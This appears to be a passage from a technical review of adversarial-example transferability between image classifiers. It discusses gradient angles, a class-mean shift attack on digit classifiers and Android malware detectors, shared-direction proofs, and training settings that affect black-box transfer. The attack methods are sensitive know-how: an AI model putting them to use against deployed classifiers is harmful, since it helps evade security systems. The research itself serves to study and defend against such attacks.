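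Adam and colleagues consider how the angle between two networks' gradients affects an attacker who wants to fool both with the same change. If the gradients are equally long and point in exactly opposite directions, any mixture of the two that harms one network helps the other. If they are perpendicular, a step along their average harms both. Adam and colleagues calculate that this change must be twice as large as one that fools a single network, but they do not rescale the averaged gradient to the length of the original gradients. With rescaling, the change only has to be √2 times as large.

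An attacker who doesn't know the sign but can query the target should be able to find it by trying a change and its negative on a few images and seeing which one works. A few images should be enough because the sign should be nearly the same for all images after accounting for their labels.

Nobody would deploy a network with 50% accuracy, so there is little to attack after one training step. Early alignment matters for security only if it affects trained networks or reveals something about the data that an attacker can use against those networks.

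### Transfer between networks with unrelated gradients

Experiments that control the angle between two networks' input gradients give the clearest evidence that it affects transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, eight trained to have parallel input gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. An iterated attack transferred at a median rate of about 92% within the parallel pairs and about 17% within the perpendicular pairs.

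Networks trained in the usual way follow this pattern less closely. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different image classifiers were almost perpendicular for most images. Adversarial images still transferred between the classifiers when any error counted as a success.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested attacks on networks that estimate the direction of movement in short films. For convolutional networks of the same size but with different random seeds, the mean cosine between input gradients was −0.08, yet half of the attacks transferred at a fixed limit on the size of the change to the input. This rate comes from only 24 outcomes on a task other than image classification, so it is weak evidence about how often attacks usually transfer, but it shows that they can transfer when the mean cosine is slightly negative.

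Dhawan's other group of models, whose wiring follows the fly's visual system, had more similar gradients, with a mean cosine of 0.14. At the fixed limit, 61% of attacks transferred between them. But when each attack used about the smallest change that fooled its source model, 15% transferred between the fly models and 29% between the convolutional networks. The size of the change therefore affects which group seems to share more weaknesses.

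The linear formula cannot easily explain the results for Dhawan's convolutional networks. The fixed limit was only 1.3 to 2.5 times the median change that a direct attack needed, and in the linear approximation a factor of 2.5 is enough only for angles below about 66°. Some image and network pairs could have much smaller angles even with an average near 90°. The attack also took 60 steps, so it could reach directions that the gradient at the original input did not indicate. One such direction, a grating that moves the opposite way, may be common to all the networks. Adding such a grating reversed the larger networks' estimates at about twice the amplitude that the optimised attack needed.

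A large budget also makes the exact direction less important. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, prove that a step k times the necessary length can fool a locally linear network along as many as k² mutually perpendicular directions, up to the input dimension. They looked for such directions in two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, with changes of length up to 5. They found an average of 44 per image that fooled the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random changes of length 5 within the space spanned by the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time.

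At most one of 25 perpendicular directions can lie along the second network's gradient. If that network is locally linear, at least one of them is 78° or more from its gradient and still fools it. A pair of convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, as 15 fooled the first network and only about two transferred.

Success rates at large budgets can therefore overstate how closely two networks' adversarial directions agree. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds that a large change may damage the image enough to confuse any classifier. In its tests with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute, the best attack had an average transfer rate of 71.9% when it could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, and 14.3% when the limit was 4/255.

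Similarity between networks' internal activities may also predict how well attacks transfer between them. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) used it to predict transfer rates with over 90% accuracy for some types of attack, but their results varied between subsets of the data.

A small angle with a positive cosine thus makes transfer likely, while a large angle does not rule it out.

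### Attacking with the class means alone

An attacker can calculate the difference between the class means, the direction that β̂ estimates, without training a network at all. Tramèr and colleagues tested this attack by shifting each image a fixed distance along the line between the two class means, towards the opposite class. For images of the digits 3 and 7 and a shift of length 4, they report these accuracies:

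| Model | Original images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

People could still read the shifted digits easily. The attack also worked on Android malware detectors. Changing fewer than 10 of an app's 1,000 yes-or-no features lowered accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear detector and 72% for a neural network.

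Tramèr and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee the attack succeeds on some inputs. They treat a network as a fixed transformation of the image into features, followed by a linear classifier. First, the shift in the image must move the features mainly along the difference between the class means in feature space. Second, the classifier's weights must have a sufficiently positive cosine with that difference. In the digit experiments, every linear or quadratic model with a non-positive cosine had low accuracy. The convolutional network did not meet the first condition, which may be why it resisted the attack better.

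The class-mean attack makes a substitute trained for one step largely redundant. In the earlier example, where the average cat and the average dog differ by a tenth of a standard deviation at every pixel, β̂ has a cosine with the true difference of about 0.49 when computed from a batch of 128 images, and 0.98 when computed from all 10,000 training images. The attack's sign is also known, since it always moves an image towards the opposite class.

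The attack may be much weaker against photograph classifiers. Averaging images of a centred digit gives a recognisable shape, but averaging photographs of cats or of dogs gives a blur, so a good classifier must rely on much more than the difference between the two averages.

A direction can be plainly present in the data and still not produce transfer between accurate models. Tramèr and colleagues added two coloured pixels to each image of a 3 or a 7, with opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use these pixels to tell the digits apart, but a quadratic model can, because the product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly. Before they added the pixels, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but their adversarial perturbations no longer transferred. An attacker had to combine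 the two perturbations to fool both models.

### Proofs that shared directions exist

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that some directions are adversarial for whole families of classifiers. They call a direction adversarial if a step of some length along it changes a correct prediction. This definition is weaker than the gradient-based one, which selects the direction of fastest change.

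For linear classifiers, the shared direction comes from the max-margin classifier, the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of training images,

w* = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i

where no α_i is negative and the sum of the α_i y_i is zero. Now take any other linear classifier w·x + b that labels every training image correctly, and let γ be its smallest value of y_i(w·x_i + b). Then

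w·w* = Σ_i α_i y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ γ Σ_i α_i > 0

Adding b changes nothing because the α_i y_i sum to zero. Every accurate linear classifier therefore has a positive cosine with w*, and a long enough step along −w* makes it misclassify any image labelled +1. For images labelled −1, the step is along +w*.

Two classifiers can both have a positive cosine with w* and still be perpendicular to each other. The theorem guarantees a shared direction, but an attacker who follows one classifier's gradient may not find it.

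Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same source. If the samples are large enough and each classifier is correct and confident on more than half of its own training data, then with high probability a single direction fools both classifiers on a large part of that data.

Their theorem for two-layer ReLU networks requires non-negative output weights and covers only inputs labelled −1. In such a network, these inputs form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the network correctly labels a −1 image and a +1 image, the line from the first to the second leaves this set, and so does a long enough line in the same direction from any other point in the set. The difference between the two images is therefore an adversarial direction for every such network, at every input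 it correctly labels −1. The networks in the analysis of early alignment have output weights of both signs, so the theorem does not cover them.

These proofs complement early alignment but do not explain it, because they apply to classifiers that already fit their data and assume almost nothing about how those classifiers were trained. Early alignment comes from the training step itself, in networks that may not classify anything correctly.

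Charles and colleagues also trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of 10,000 handwritten digits. Adversarial changes often transferred from one neural network to another, and to some extent from neural networks to linear classifiers. Changes made for the linear classifiers affected the neural networks little more than random noise did. By contrast, the class-mean attack fooled fully connected networks on similar data. The two results are compatible because the weights of a trained linear classifier can point in a very different direction from the difference between the class means.

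### Whether early alignment lasts

BenShmuel suggests that similar early updates could bring two networks close to the same local minimum and keep them more alike for the rest of training. To test this, BenShmuel trained two pairs of networks with the convolutional Architecture B over many epochs to tell aeroplanes from cars. All networks used Adam and a batch size of 128. One pair had a learning rate of 0.01, which should cause strong early alignment, and the other had a rate of 0.0001, which should cause little.

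Both pairs reached about the same accuracy, but the final angles between their adversarial directions were very different. A second experiment with cats and dogs gave a similar result. BenShmuel tentatively suggests that early alignment explains the difference.

However, the learning rate differed throughout training, not just in the first steps. Architecture B's first-layer weights start with a typical size of 0.11 under PyTorch's default initialisation. If a weight's gradients vary randomly in sign, Adam moves the weight by roughly η√T over T steps. After 50 epochs, or 3,950 steps, this is about 6% of the weight's starting size at the lower rate and about six times its starting size at the higher one. The networks with the lower rate could therefore keep much more of their random starting weights, which would keep their adversarial directions different even if the first steps had no lasting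 effect.

To test whether early alignment persists, an experimenter could vary the learning rate during only the first 20 steps. One group of network pairs would use 0.01 and another 0.0001, and both would then continue at the same rate. The experimenter should reset Adam's running averages at the switch, because otherwise gradients from the first phase would affect its average of squared gradients for about 1,000 steps. If the alignment lasts, the first group should still have a larger positive cosine at the end of training.

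Even this would not separate the effect of a shared direction from that of a large initial movement. A third group could take equally large first steps on images of mean-zero noise, with separate images for each network, so that the networks move far from their starting weights but not in the same direction. If they ended up as closely aligned as the first group, the cause would be the size of the early steps rather than their direction.

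Three things suggest that the early direction will fade. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves a weight as far as 100 steps of the same sign at 0.0001, so training at the lower rate could undo that step in little more than an epoch. The first update also lies mostly in high-variance directions such as brightness, and Prach and Lampert's networks could classify CIFAR-10 well without those directions. In Loo and colleagues' experiments, adversarial examples computed from a network's initial kernel did not transfer at all to the fully trained network.

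However, Adam could preserve part of the early movement, because its first step also moves the weights in directions along which the images hardly vary. Later gradients in those directions are small and may do little to push the weights consistently back towards their starting values. If early alignment survives, it may be easier to find in those directions than in the full adversarial direction.

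### Substitutes that stop training early

Early stopping of a substitute's training improves transfer, but it happens much later than early alignment. In one experiment in *Going Further*, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, with the learning rate divided by 10 at epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten target networks, the best time to stop was between epochs 51 and 55. At a batch size of 128, epoch 50 ends after about 19,500 steps, whereas BenShmuel observed early alignment after one step. By epoch 50, the substitute has also learned a great deal about the classes.

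The best time to stop training a substitute depends on when the learning rate is reduced. Five further substitutes each had a single reduction, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. For each one, transfer peaked shortly after the reduction, though the peak was weaker when the reduction came at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking.

The sharpness of the loss also dropped suddenly each time the standard schedule reduced the learning rate. The researchers think training first moves back and forth across a valley in the loss, then descends into it when the learning rate falls. They think further training settles in a narrow hole where the network's features are too specific to transfer well.

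They tested this by training substitutes with methods that keep sharpness low. The most successful was SAM, which calculates each update from the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Over a full training run, SAM produced better substitutes than early stopping, by up to 28.8 percentage points.

These results strengthen the objection to BenShmuel's long runs. Changing the learning rate after tens of epochs can substantially alter transfer, so two runs that use different rates throughout could differ in transfer for reasons unrelated to their first steps.

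### Transfer through learned features

A widely used explanation of transfer, which goes back to work by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data. *Going Further* sets out their definitions. A feature is a function that assigns a number to each image. It is predictive if its average product with the label, E[y f(x)], is positive, and robust if this average stays positive when an attacker may change every image within a given limit. Features that are predictive but not robust help a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them. Two networks that rely on the same non-robust feature will share a weakness, even if their weights are unrelated.

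The class-mean difference is a simple example. The feature is each image's signed distance from the midpoint between the class means, measured along the line joining them. If the means are 2m apart, the average product of this distance and the label is m. An attacker who can move every image by ε can reduce this average to m − ε, so the feature is not robust once ε reaches m. In the cat and dog example, with pixel values between 0 and 1, m is about 0.69, which corresponds to a change of only about 3/255 at each pixel.

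The two explanations overlap. To the extent that early alignment comes from the class means, both networks have started to learn the same non-robust feature, even if their accuracy has not improved. The parts that come from image covariance or the mean image would appear even with random labels, so they are not predictive features. Their sign can also vary between pairs of networks. For trained networks, learned features are the more natural explanation because they account for both the networks' accuracy and a consistent increase in the target's loss.

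*Going Further* disputes that networks learn non-robust features after robust ones, but not that shared non-robust features cause transfer. The researchers trained substitutes on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If networks learned non-robust features later, transfer from the second substitute should have kept improving late in training. Instead, transfer from both substitutes peaked between about epochs 50 and 100 and then declined.

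Evidence from adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from adversarial examples to resist attack, also suggests that shared weaknesses depend on the features networks learn to use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared four such classifiers of different designs with four ordinary ones. For each image, it mapped whether the loss gradient at each pixel was positive, negative or negligible, and compared these maps between classifiers. The maps agreed consistently among the adversarially trained classifiers, but the similarity was near zero for all other pairs.

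Attacks transferred more readily where the maps agreed, but the rates were modest. A standard iterated attack that changed each pixel by up to 4/255 transferred between adversarially trained classifiers 1.4% to 13.6% of the time. Direct attacks on the same classifiers succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, so some of the transfer rates were low partly because the targets were hard to fool. A shared architecture did not help much. Between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, the same attack transferred 0.4% or 5.6% of the time, depending on which network the attack was computed on.

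### Should transfer studies control for early alignment?

BenShmuel distinguishes early transferability, which depends on the experimenter's settings, from "traditional" transferability, which develops as networks learn and does not depend on those settings. A researcher who ignores the difference might, for example, attribute good transfer to the dataset when the real cause is a high learning rate. BenShmuel therefore advises researchers to isolate the early effect and argues that black-box attacks are more reliable when they do not depend on it.

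The warning about settings applies whether or not early alignment lasts. BenShmuel's long runs had similar accuracy but very different angles, so matching networks for accuracy doesn't ensure a fair comparison of transfer. A real attacker also rarely knows how the target was trained, so a study that uses the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size for substitute and target may report more transfer than the attacker would achieve. Varying the two networks' settings separately would reveal any such overestimate.

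The proposed division into two kinds of transfer is harder to defend. *Going Further* shows that transfer between well-trained networks also depends on the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser, so no purely "traditional" part is free of such choices. We also cannot yet subtract the early part from a trained network's transfer rate, because BenShmuel's runs do not show how much of that part remains.

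Most transfer studies would only need to report their training settings in full and repeat the main comparison with different settings for the target. Studies of how transfer develops during training should also record signed cosines from before the first step and compare each substitute with the class-mean attack at the same perturbation size. If a substitute from the first few steps fools trained networks no better than the class means do, the attacker has gained nothing from the network itself.

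Defenders can make little use of early alignment so far. Smaller first steps might delay the alignment of a network's adversarial direction with those of other networks, but the network would still have to learn from the same data. In the digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, the accurate linear and quadratic models all had weights with a positive cosine to the class-mean difference. Avoiding a large first step would not remove that weakness.
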